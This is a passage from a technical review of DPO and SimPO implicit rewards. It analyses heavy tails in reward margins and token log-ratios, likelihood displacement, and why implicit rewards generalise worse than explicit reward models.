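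Length affects the SimPO distributions even though the reward is an average. On held-out responses, Meng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.34 between a response's length and its average log-probability under the SimPO model. The correlation was 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation. On the training pairs, SimPO's margins were positive whatever the two responses' difference in length, and larger than the starting model's. Without normalisation, margins were negative when the preferred response was shorter. Length can therefore contribute to the spread in a pooled plot, by an amount that depends on the method.

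### DPO margins

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) plotted the margins of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the training pairs of Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 conversations with an assistant. They define these margins with the implicit reward of the DPO-trained policy, so the spread reflects training. They noted that the tails of the density plot extend beyond the marked percentiles and concluded that the dataset contains notable outliers. They think the model has little left to learn from pairs with very large positive margins, and that pairs with very negative margins may be mislabelled.

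Every continuous distribution has 5% of its values above its 95th percentile, so tails that extend beyond a percentile are not evidence of outliers. The number of pairs far from the mean would be more informative. In a normal distribution, 0.27% of values are more than three standard deviations from the mean, or about 460 of 170,000 pairs. With exponential tails on both sides, 1.4% are, or about 2,400 pairs.

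Wu and colleagues base their treatment of outliers on the three-standard-deviation rule. They keep 80% of each batch, choosing pairs at random with weights that follow a normal curve around the average margin, so a pair three standard deviations away has about 1% of the weight of a pair at the average. The normal curve is a convenient choice of weights, and they do not test whether the margins follow it. If the margins had heavy tails, a few extreme pairs could inflate the estimated standard deviation and make other unusual pairs look ordinary.

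Their data also show that a mixture can easily look heavy-tailed. Wu and colleagues made a second dataset by replacing the rejected responses with text from a fine-tuned Pythia model, which produced pairs with a larger gap in quality. The distribution of margins widened as they mixed in more of these pairs. For example, a mixture could draw 90% of its margins from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% from another with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3. This mixture isn't heavy-tailed, because both components are normal, but about 1.8% of its margins would be more than three overall standard deviations from the mean, nearly seven times the share in a normal distribution.

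The choice of β also affects the spread. When Wu and colleagues adjusted β for each pair instead of once per batch, the range of margins after training became wider. Comparing two DPO plots therefore requires knowing the dataset, the value of β and how β was set.

### Raw log-probability differences

The widest published margins are in *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026), which plots them for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on an axis of about ±400. *RMO* defines the margin as log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), without a reference model, β or division by length, so these are not DPO or SimPO margins. Length alone can produce values this large. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, 300 extra tokens lower a response's total by 300 nats. DPO would remove most of that difference by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, and SimPO would remove all of it by averaging over tokens.

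Each value in the plot is also an average over a batch of pairs, so the width depends on how Ru and colleagues sorted the pairs into batches. They compared random batches with batches designed to contain very similar or very different margins. Grouping similar pairs spreads the batch averages out, because a batch of extreme pairs has an extreme average, while mixing the pairs brings the averages closer together, even though the individual margins are the same. The vertical axis is the square root of the density, so a density of 1% of the peak appears at 10% of its height, which makes thin tails look thicker. The plot is useful for comparing ways of forming batches, but little can be learned from it about the tails of an implicit reward.

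### Token-level rewards

Im and colleagues measured token-level rewards, without the factor β, after training on UltraFeedback. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained with DPO, most were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was most often near −10. These rewards are log-ratios, so a value of −10 means that training made the token about 22,000 times less likely in its context. At β = 0.01, which Im and colleagues chose for this model, such a token lowers the response's implicit reward by only 0.1.

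The gap between −2.5 and −10 makes the tail look heavier than it is, because it compares all tokens with the lowest token in each response. A response with 300 tokens has 300 chances to contain an unusual one, so its lowest value is roughly the level that only one token in 300 falls below. A plot of the minima consists entirely of these rare values, which are barely visible in a plot of all the tokens.

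Im and colleagues report more detailed figures for Mistral 7B Instruct, which show how large this effect can be. After DPO, 4.9% of the model's tokens had log-ratios below −2, and these averaged −4.1. A 300-token response would contain about 15 such tokens. If the log-ratios below −2 follow an exponential distribution, the lowest of the 15 would average about −9. A normal distribution with the same overall mean and standard deviation would give a minimum of only about −3.3. Minima near −10 therefore rule out a distribution close to normal but do not require a heavy tail.

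The same figures can be used to check roughly whether the tail is exponential. In an exponential tail, the values beyond any threshold exceed it by the same average amount, e. The expected largest excess among m such values is then about e · (log m + 0.58). For Mistral under DPO, 2,880 tokens had log-ratios below −2, by an average of 2.09. The expected largest excess is 2.09 × 8.54 = 17.8, so the lowest log-ratio should be about −19.8. Im and colleagues observed a lowest value of −22.6. The table gives the same calculation for both methods and for OLMo 7B, another open model, with 55,000 to 59,000 tokens in each row.

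| Model and method | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Tokens below threshold | Average below threshold | Lowest observed | Lowest expected from an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | −0.30 | 1.06 | −2.0 | 4.9% | −4.1 | −22.6 | −19.8 |
| Mistral, SimPO | −0.93 | 2.50 | −6.2 | 5.0% | −9.5 | −31.5 | −34.6 |
| OLMo, DPO | −0.16 | 1.38 | −2.0 | 1.8% | −5.9 | −57.4 | −31.3 |
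| OLMo, SimPO | −0.06 | 0.52 | −2.0 | 0.8% | −4.1 | −15.1 | −16.2 |

The SimPO rows also contain log-ratios to the starting model, so they describe how training changed the tokens and not the SimPO reward itself.

None of the four distributions is close to normal. The lowest of about 55,000 normally distributed values would be a little over 4 standard deviations below the mean, but the lowest observed values are 12 to 41 standard deviations below it. An exponential tail fits much better. For both SimPO runs, it predicts a lower minimum than Im and colleagues observed. For Mistral under DPO, it would produce a value at least as low as the observed −22.6 about 14% of the time.

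OLMo under DPO is the exception and provides the best evidence for a heavy tail in these four runs, but that evidence depends on one token with a log-ratio of −57.4. An exponential tail with the same average excess would produce a value that low or lower in only about one in 1,400 samples of this size. This calculation also treats tokens as independent, although an unusual passage can contain several extreme tokens, and a single formatting habit that training removed could affect many responses.

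Im and colleagues provide more evidence from N-DPO, their variant of DPO, which divides rewards by length and penalises changes in the pair's total probability. On Llama, N-DPO moved the lowest value in each response closer to zero but left the overall distribution much the same. On Mistral, the lowest log-ratio was −40.3, compared with −22.6 for DPO. By the same calculation, an exponential tail would produce a value that low about once in 290 samples. The N-DPO run also used a learning rate three times as high and a different β, so the difference may not be due to the penalty alone. On OLMo, N-DPO raised the lowest value from −57.4 to −27.9, which an exponential tail would still reach only about once in 65 samples. The most extreme log-ratio therefore varies widely between models and training settings, and a result from one run may not apply to another.

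These extreme tokens account for much of the change in a response's probability. For Mistral under DPO, the 4.9% of tokens below −2 contributed 68% of the net fall in log-probability, calculated by multiplying the averages by the token counts. This supports Im and colleagues' conclusion that a small set of tokens is responsible for much of the likelihood displacement. Some concentration is inevitable, though, because these tokens were selected for falling furthest. In a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the lowest 4.9% would contribute about 41%.

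Many of the extreme tokens carry little meaning on their own. Im and colleagues classified 54% of Mistral's extreme tokens under DPO as word fragments, 19% as function words such as "the" and 12% as punctuation. For OLMo, 36% were content words and 20% were whitespace, nearly all of it line breaks. The pooled distribution therefore mixes several kinds of token, and differences between them can make its tail look heavier, just as mixing pairs of different quality can. These counts are not evidence that training affects line breaks or full stops more than other tokens, because common tokens will appear often in any such list.

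### Is "heavy-tailed" an accurate label?

The token-level log-ratios are heavy-tailed if the term means only that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Under the standard definition, there is suggestive evidence of heavy tails for OLMo under DPO and for N-DPO, and none for the other runs. For margins, the evidence consists of plots and percentiles from the middle of the distribution. The wide axis in the plot by Sun and colleagues suggests heavy tails, but short responses could explain it. Wu and colleagues and Im and colleagues use the term "outliers", which describes their data without implying how the tail decays.

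A heavy tail at the token level would not show that rewards for whole responses are heavy-tailed either. The sum of the log-ratios usually has such a tail too, but extreme values can cancel within a response, and again in the margin if both responses contain the same unlikely phrase. Measuring the tail of the response reward or the margin therefore requires the sums themselves. None of these distributions measures the error in a reward, because that would require a gold reward for comparison.

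Anyone with the saved log-probabilities could produce better evidence without new training runs. One useful statistic is the average excess over a threshold, recalculated as the threshold moves further into the tail. It stays constant for an exponential tail and keeps growing for a typical heavy one, such as a power law or a lognormal. It also uses many extreme values, whereas the rough test above uses only one. An exponential Q–Q plot of the same values would show whether a single token or pair was responsible for the result.

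Comparing minima across responses of different lengths would help show whether the tail is exponential or a power law. Doubling the number of tokens lowers the expected minimum by a fixed amount if the tail is exponential (about 1.4 nats with Mistral's figures for DPO), but multiplies it by a fixed factor if the tail is a power law, so the drop grows with each doubling. Researchers could also shuffle the log-ratios among responses, keeping each response's length fixed, and recompute the minima. If the shuffled minima match the real ones, the lowest value in each response depends only on the pooled distribution and the number of tokens. If the real minima are closer to zero, the extreme tokens are clustered in a minority of responses.

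Researchers should run each of these tests separately for short and long responses and for each source of pairs, because a mixture of distributions can look like a heavy tail. They would also need to repeat the tests on new responses from the reference model and the trained policy, because most published measurements use preference pairs and so cannot show how often the trained policy generates a response with an extreme reward.

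## Why does training push some implicit rewards to extremes?

The loss on a preference pair keeps falling as the reward margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. Large margins have to come mainly from rejected responses losing probability, and preferred responses often lose probability as well. Researchers disagree about why preferred responses lose probability, and have blamed labels that look certain, missing normalisation, similarity between the two responses and the shape of the reward function.

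### Pairs with only one label

Suppose annotators would prefer one response to another 90% of the time. With many labels for the pair, the average DPO loss at margin m is

0.9 · log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.1 · log(1 + e^m)

If 90% of annotators would prefer the chosen response, the expected loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.9, which gives a margin m of log 9, or about 2.2. But preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, and a single label looks the same whether 90% or 100% of annotators would agree with it. The loss on that label has no term for the annotators who would disagree, so it keeps falling towards zero as the margin goes to infinity.

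If annotators do disagree, too large a margin makes the model predict preferences less well than it did before training. Measured against the 90% preference, the average loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, where training starts. It is 0.33 at a margin of 2.2 and 1.00 at 10, and it rises above its starting value once the margin passes about 6.9.

The margin grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the margin of an isolated pair grows at the rate k · σ(−m), where k is β² times the squared length of the gradient of the log-ratio difference. If k is constant and the margin starts at zero, then after time t

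m + e^m − 1 = kt

For large margins, m is therefore close to log(kt). If time is measured so that k = 1, the margin reaches log 9 (about 2.2) at about t = 10 and reaches 10 at about t = 22,000. After that, each doubling of the training time adds about 0.69 to the margin, or 6.9 nats of log-ratio at β = 0.1.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses this runaway for a whole dataset, assuming that each response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum only as every margin goes to infinity, whatever the value of β. The rejected responses' probabilities must go to zero, but those of the preferred responses only need to stay above zero. A policy can therefore come arbitrarily close to the minimum while giving almost all its probability to responses outside the dataset.

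Fisch and colleagues point out that β can slow the approach to this outcome but cannot change it. By the formula above, training long enough to separate the two log-ratios by 92 nats at β = 0.1 would separate them by 14 nats at β = 1, and the separation would keep growing in both cases.

Real training usually stops far short of the limit, often after a single pass through the data. Conflicting pairs can make the optimum finite. If annotators preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the best margins would all be zero. A consistent ranking of the three would not make the optimum finite, because the lowest-ranked response never wins and its reward can fall without bound.

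### The weight of each pair

A pair's weight in the DPO gradient, βσ(−m), shrinks as its margin m grows. The table shows the logistic factor, σ(−m), and SimPO's equivalent, σ(γ − m).

| Reward margin | DPO | SimPO with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000006 |

A pair with a margin of −20 has only twice the weight of a pair at zero, so a badly mislabelled pair cannot dominate training through its weight alone. But it keeps nearly all of that weight until its margin approaches zero, while a pair with a margin of 20 has almost none. In the units above, an isolated pair takes 21 units to go from −20 to 0 and another 485 million to go from 0 to 20.

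Continued training on a single pair is therefore unlikely to cause very large positive margins. Pairs share the model's parameters, so updates for other pairs can widen a pair's margin long after its own weight has fallen close to zero. A few steps can also have large effects if the log-probabilities are very sensitive to the parameters, because the bound on the weight does not limit the gradients it multiplies.

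SimPO's target margin γ shifts the reward margin at which the logistic factor equals one half from 0 to γ. When the reward margin is large, this multiplies a pair's gradient weight by about e^γ, which is 2.7 for γ = 1 and 5.0 for γ = 1.6. Pairs therefore contribute for longer, and after long training the reward margin is larger by about γ, but the optimal margin is infinite with or without γ.

Response length also matters in SimPO. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, compare how different losses weight the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. DPO weights the two equally, whereas SimPO divides each weight by the length of the response. With β = 2, a 100-token preferred response has a weight of 0.02 and a 60-token rejected response has a weight of 0.033, both multiplied by the same logistic factor.

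### Why the left tail grows

A preferred response can gain only a limited amount of probability. If its DPO reward cannot exceed 8, as in the earlier example of a 100-token response, a margin of 20 requires a rejected reward of −12 or lower. The limit is tighter in SimPO. A preferred response with an average log-probability of −0.8 can gain at most 1.6 in reward at β = 2, so any further growth in the margin has to come from lowering the rejected response's reward.

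The loss depends only on the margin between the two rewards, so the preferred response's reward can fall along with the rejected one's. Repeated labels for the same pair would not change this, because they could determine only the margin and not the individual rewards.

For responses from the reference model, the average DPO reward equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it falls below zero as soon as training changes the policy. The right tail is so light under the reference model that positive log-ratios can add at most 1 nat to the average log-ratio. Almost all of a large fall therefore has to come from the left tail. If KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 30 nats, negative log-ratios contribute between −30 and −31 nats to the average log-ratio.

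Rafailov and colleagues used the identity to explain why preferred responses lose probability. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before DPO and use the result as the reference model. If that model reproduces the distribution of preferred responses, the identity applies to them, and their average reward has to fall. In an experiment on Reddit summaries, when DPO followed such fine-tuning, the rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declined while the margin between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the average reward showed little trend and the preferred responses' rewards stayed above zero.

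The identity is exact only for new samples from the reference model. A fine-tuned model only approximates the distribution of preferred responses. DPO also trains on those responses themselves, which could raise their rewards even while the average for new samples falls. The identity also gives only the sign of the average change, not its size or which responses change most.

### Where the lost probability goes

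Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the displaced probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Im and colleagues illustrate displacement with three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair prefers B to A. In their illustration, the likelihoods of A and B both fall while C's stays the same, so the total drops below 1 and C's share of it rises. These likelihoods must be unnormalised scores, because a language model's softmax makes its probabilities sum to 1 at every step. If the probabilities of A and B both fall, C's must rise by the same total amount.

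The table shows two ways of making B twice as likely as A, with β = 0.1.

| | A (rejected) | B (preferred) | C (unseen) | Margin | Average reward under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| B gains | 0.237 | 0.473 | 0.290 | 0.098 | −0.008 |
| A and B both fall | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.098 | −0.042 |

The DPO loss is the same in the last two rows, but gradient descent would lead to the second row if each response had an independent logit (the score that the softmax converts into a probability). The difference between the log-probabilities of B and A is the difference between their logits, so each step would raise B's logit, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. B's probability would therefore rise. The loss permits displacement in this example, but displacement also requires the responses to share parameters.

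Chen and colleagues derived when shared parameters have this effect. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. For a small DPO step on one pair, the log-probability of the preferred response changes in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The first term is the direct effect of raising the preferred response, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected one. If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 1.5 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the expression equals 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The rejected response changes by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05 on the same scale, so the margin grows although both responses lose probability. If the two gradients were equally long, the preferred response could not lose probability, however similar their directions. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients typically point in similar directions during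 fine-tuning.

Where the probability goes depends on which parameters the responses share. Fisch and colleagues studied a bag-of-words model, in which each word has the same probability at every position. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "sat" and "ran", all equally likely at first, and the only training pair prefers "the cat sat" to "the cat ran". Training raises the logit of "sat" and lowers that of "ran" by the same amount. Once each has moved by 5, the log-ratios differ by 10 nats, which is a margin of only 1.0 at β = 0.1. By then, the probability of "the cat sat" has risen slightly from 1.6% and then fallen to 0.004%, while "sat sat sat" has reached 96%. A real language model takes account of context, so it need not fail this way, but the example shows that the preferred response can lose almost all its probability even when the margin is modest.

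### Why a few tokens change most

The token-level measurements show that a small share of tokens accounts for much of the fall in log-probability. Im and colleagues attribute this to tokens with very low probabilities, which they argue dominate the update because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p.

The gradient stays bounded despite the division by p, because the gradient of a softmax probability is itself roughly proportional to p when p is small, so the two factors cancel. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) uses the standard formula for the gradient with respect to the logits, in which the component for the token itself is 1 − p. That component is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99, 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01, and only about 1% larger than that for a token with a probability of one in 10 million. Unlikely tokens therefore contribute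 much more to the gradient than likely ones, but extremely unlikely tokens contribute only slightly more than merely unlikely ones.

The effect of a logit shift on a token's log-probability also depends on how likely the token already is. Lowering a token's logit by 1 reduces its log-probability by 0.99 nats if its probability was 0.01, but by only 0.017 nats if it was 0.99. Even if training shifted every token's logit equally, the log-ratios would be concentrated among unlikely tokens. A very unlikely token's log-probability keeps falling one for one with its logit, so the decline doesn't slow as training continues to lower the logit.

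A rejected response often contains such tokens, and lowering their probability shifts probability to the tokens that are already most likely. When a step lowers a rejected token's log-probability, every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability. Where the preferred and rejected responses have the same preceding text, the step that raises the preferred token's log-probability cancels these side effects. After the responses diverge, the cancellation is no longer exact because their contexts differ. Mouiche and Bahi, following earlier work, call the resulting concentration of probability on the most likely outputs the squeezing effect.

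In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on Anthropic HH, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.9 nats and that of rejected responses fell by 26.4, so the margin between them, before multiplying by β, grew by 14.5. The log-probability of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.9.

### What evidence separates the explanations?

A common explanation is that the two responses in a preference pair are similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier works that give this explanation, although they measured similarity differently.

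The clearest evidence for the role of shared parameters comes from experiments in which Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt with single-token answers. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but in that case variants such as "yes" gained. These falls point to shared parameters because, with independent logits, the preferred token could only have gained probability.

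Displacement also occurred in experiments without the initial fine-tuning, so the argument from the average-reward identity cannot be the whole explanation. It occurred with IPO too, a variant of DPO whose squared loss has a finite target margin, so an infinite optimum is not necessary. On ordinary preference datasets, Razin and colleagues used a similarity score based on the model's hidden states to identify the pairs that contributed most to displacement. Other similarity measures, including text-based ones, did not identify them.

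Mouiche and Bahi's comparison of training methods suggests that the infinite optimum still affects how far the probabilities fall. All figures are changes in nats for the Pythia model on Anthropic HH.

| Method | Preferred responses | Margin before multiplying by β | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | 14.5 | −27.6 |
| DPO after extended fine-tuning | −12.2 | 8.9 | −20.3 |
| IPO | −1.0 | 8.5 | −7.8 |
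| Gated DPO | +1.2 | 8.5 | −1.4 |

IPO's finite target removed most of the fall in the preferred responses' log-probability. Gated DPO, which Mouiche and Bahi propose, shrinks the rejected response's log-ratio in the loss once that response is already unlikely. It reached the same margin as IPO while the preferred responses became more likely. DPO after extended fine-tuning also had a similar margin, but its preferred responses fell by 12.2 nats, so the size of the margin does not determine how far they fall. The gated DPO result supports the idea that pushing down unlikely responses causes much of the fall, though gating also keeps the pair's weight from fading, which helps the preferred response directly.

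The effect of DPO varied widely between models. On Anthropic HH, preferred responses fell by 6.2 nats in Qwen1.5 7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA 7B. On UltraFeedback, they rose by 1.1 nats in LLaMA 7B. All these runs used the same loss, so neither its treatment of labels as certain nor its lack of normalisation can explain the differences alone. Differences in how strongly the responses' gradients overlap could explain them, but Mouiche and Bahi did not report that overlap.

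One explanation based on the reward function concerns its logarithm. In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) note that raising a likelihood from 0.10 to 0.15 adds 0.40 to its logarithm, but raising it from 0.60 to 0.65 adds only 0.08. The same difference in likelihood therefore produces a larger margin when both likelihoods are low, which they argue leads training to lower both. Their method adds a parameter α that changes the shape of SimPO's reward, and α = 0 gives the original logarithm. In tests on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, displacement was largest for α near zero and smaller for large positive or negative values.

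The gradient analysis explains this pattern better than the steepness of the logarithm at low likelihoods, which cannot explain it alone because almost all the reward functions tested are also steeper there. When α is large, pairs that the model already ranks correctly stop contributing to the gradient much sooner. In one worked example with a positive margin, the gradient is 1.26 at α = 0, 0.44 at α = 1 and about 0.00000002 at α = 2.

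*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the KL penalty. It proves that the DPO loss also corresponds to a version of the RLHF objective that penalises changes only to the responses in the dataset. For each such response, the penalty is proportional to t log t, where t is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Cutting the response's probability to about 37% of its original value (t = 1/e) minimises this penalty. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward, every optimal policy for this version cuts the probability at least that far. The DPO loss is therefore compatible with displacement, but it also corresponds to the full objective, so the proof doesn't establish which solution training will reach.

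Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, or passes through the data. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. With a reward of β · (log t)/t in place of DPO's β · log t, only 4.21% did. They attribute the difference to stronger regularisation of responses that have lost probability. The new reward also falls much faster as a response loses probability. At β = 0.01, a fall of 5 nats takes it to −7.4, whereas DPO's reward needs a fall of 742 nats. As in AlphaPO, changing the reward's shape makes pairs lose their weight after smaller changes in probability, so these experiments do not separate the effect of the shape from that of the logistic loss's slow saturation.

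Im and colleagues favour missing normalisation as the explanation because it applies to both DPO and SimPO, with or without a reference model. In their experiments, penalising changes in the pair's total probability reduced displacement, particularly for DPO. This supports their account of what the loss leaves unconstrained, but the penalty would counteract a fall in both responses' probabilities whatever its cause.

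None of these experiments directly tests the effect of labels that treat a preference as certain. Researchers could collect many labels for each pair, then train one model on a single label per pair and another on the observed proportions. If certainty in the labels causes the extremes, the second model's margins should settle near the values that the proportions imply. If preferred responses still lost probability at those margins, the cause would have to be the parameters that the two responses share.

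## Does an extreme implicit reward mean a better response?

A high DPO reward means that training has made a response much more likely than it was under the reference model. Annotators may prefer that response, but it may also just share words with preferred responses or have won a single comparison by luck. The implicit reward is exactly right under strict conditions, but in experiments it often ranks new responses less accurately than a separate reward model trained on the same pairs.

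### When the log-ratio is the right reward

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive conditions under which DPO's reward is correct. Let π* be the target, the policy that training should reach. In their set-up, the reference model writes the preferred responses and a third policy, π_l, writes the rejected ones. The log-ratio is the right reward if, for some β,

π_ref(y)/π_l(y) is proportional to (π*(y)/π_ref(y))^β

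In other words, the step from π_l to the reference model must favour the same responses as the step from the reference model to the target. Won and colleagues call the normalised ratio π*/π_ref the differential information distribution, because it describes what the reference model still has to learn.

To see why this works, suppose a pair has one response from each model. The odds that the reference model wrote y₁ and π_l wrote y₂, rather than the reverse, are π_ref(y₁)π_l(y₂) to π_ref(y₂)π_l(y₁). Under the condition, these odds equal [(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) / (π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))]^β. DPO's reward implies the same odds when the policy equals the target π*.

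For example, suppose β = 1, the reference model gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, and the target gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The condition then requires π_l to produce A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. In pairs that contain both, A is preferred 80% of the time. The target's log-ratios for A and B differ by log 4, and the logistic function of log 4 is also 0.8.

Won and colleagues prove that, if the dataset is large enough to cover every response, no other reward recovers the target from such data, except the same reward with a constant added. The reward is also correct only relative to the target. If the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones mainly in style, the target is a policy with more of that style, and a response can get a high reward for its style even if its content is poor.

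In a small synthetic experiment that satisfied the condition exactly, DPO came closer to the target than several alternatives, including SimPO. Won and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B on two real datasets, using either the log-ratio or the plain log-probability as the reward. A separate reward model scored responses higher when the model was trained with the log-ratio. This result favours the log-ratio over one alternative but does not show that real preference data satisfy the condition.

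A low reward for a preferred response is not necessarily an error either. If the target spreads its probability more widely than the reference model, the responses the reference model favours must lose probability, and these often include preferred responses. On UltraFeedback, Won and colleagues estimated the entropy of the differential information, a measure of its spread, at 464 to 696 nats depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference model. They also tested a variant of DPO designed to raise the probability of preferred responses. On one dataset, the variant won 24.0% of comparisons in Arena-Hard, a test of instruction following, while ordinary DPO won 25.4% to 30.0%. The variant did better on factual questions.

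### How well implicit rewards rank new responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with the separate (explicit) reward models used in RLHF. They trained both kinds on one of three preference datasets and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. On the same dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, so the two were about equal. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

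The implicit reward also did worse when used for training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. After two rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because they trained the explicit reward models for one epoch and the DPO models for two, at different learning rates.

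In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison and looked for the cause. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and loss, so the two types differed only in how they computed the reward. The table gives the average accuracy of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

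| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Held-out pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

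The implicit models did worst when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. After training on maths, their accuracy fell to chance on maths problems from another benchmark, while the explicit models remained almost perfect. When the subject changed, the implicit models did as well as the explicit models or better. Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit models led by 10 points on maths and code after training on chat. On held-out chat data, the explicit models led by about 11 points, which differs from the earlier study's result.

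These figures measure how often a reward ranks two responses correctly, and a pair with a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a pair with a margin of 10. They therefore do not measure whether accuracy improves as the margin grows, which matters for methods that choose training pairs by their reward gap.

### Why wording matters so much

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the way each kind of reward generalises from one response to another. An explicit model computes its reward from the hidden representation of the whole response, a vector that the network produces from the text. Suppose training changes only the final layer. A small step on one pair then changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

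h_new · (h_w − h_l)

where h_w and h_l are the representations of the preferred and rejected responses. The new response gains if its representation is more like the preferred one's, even if the two have no words in common. Hidden representations often reflect meaning, so an explicit reward can carry over to a paraphrase.

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two tokens' contexts multiplied by a coefficient. For a token a in the new response and a token b in the preferred one, the coefficient is

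1[a = b] − π(a | context of b) − π(b | context of a) + Σ_v π(v | context of a) · π(v | context of b)

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens and tends to be negative for different tokens that could easily replace each other. Training on a preferred response can therefore lower the reward of another response that means the same thing.

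Consider a prompt with four possible one-token answers: "Yes" (probability 0.4), "Sure" (0.3), "No" (0.2) and "Nope" (0.1). One small step on a pair with "Yes" chosen and "No" rejected raises the logit of "Yes" by one unit and lowers that of "No" by one unit. The log-probabilities then change by 0.8 for "Yes", −1.2 for "No" and −0.2 for both "Sure" and "Nope". The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" started equal and changed by the same amount, so they don't distinguish the two answers.

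Razin and colleagues prove that this tie persists throughout training if the hidden representations are fixed and every training response is a single token. The implicit reward then has an accuracy of exactly 50% on tokens that never appeared in training, however good the representations are. An explicit reward trained for long enough correctly ranks at least the pairs that an ideal linear separator of the training representations would rank correctly.

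With longer responses and all parameters trained, implicit rewards can rank responses less accurately than chance. Razin and colleagues trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time because they systematically preferred the disagreement.

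Razin and colleagues challenge a competing explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that a model can recognise correct responses by a margin δ without raising their total probability by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so if correct responses started with a total probability of 10^(−30), the model would still almost never produce one. In a test on routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start, implicit models recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy but generated none. Explicit models recognised them with 98.0% accuracy.

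They also found that two other differences did not explain the gap. Explicit rewards trained on the representations of all intermediate tokens did not show the weakness, and removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not fix it. The second result suggests that SimPO, which has no reference model, may have the same problem, although it also averages over tokens.

### Chance labels on rare responses

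Even a reward that generalises well can learn from a misleading label. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024), which introduces the training method POWER-DL, describes two errors caused by poor coverage, meaning that the dataset has few comparisons for some responses. In Type I reward hacking, a rare poor response wins by chance and training makes it too likely. In Type II, training suppresses a rare good response because it lost by chance.

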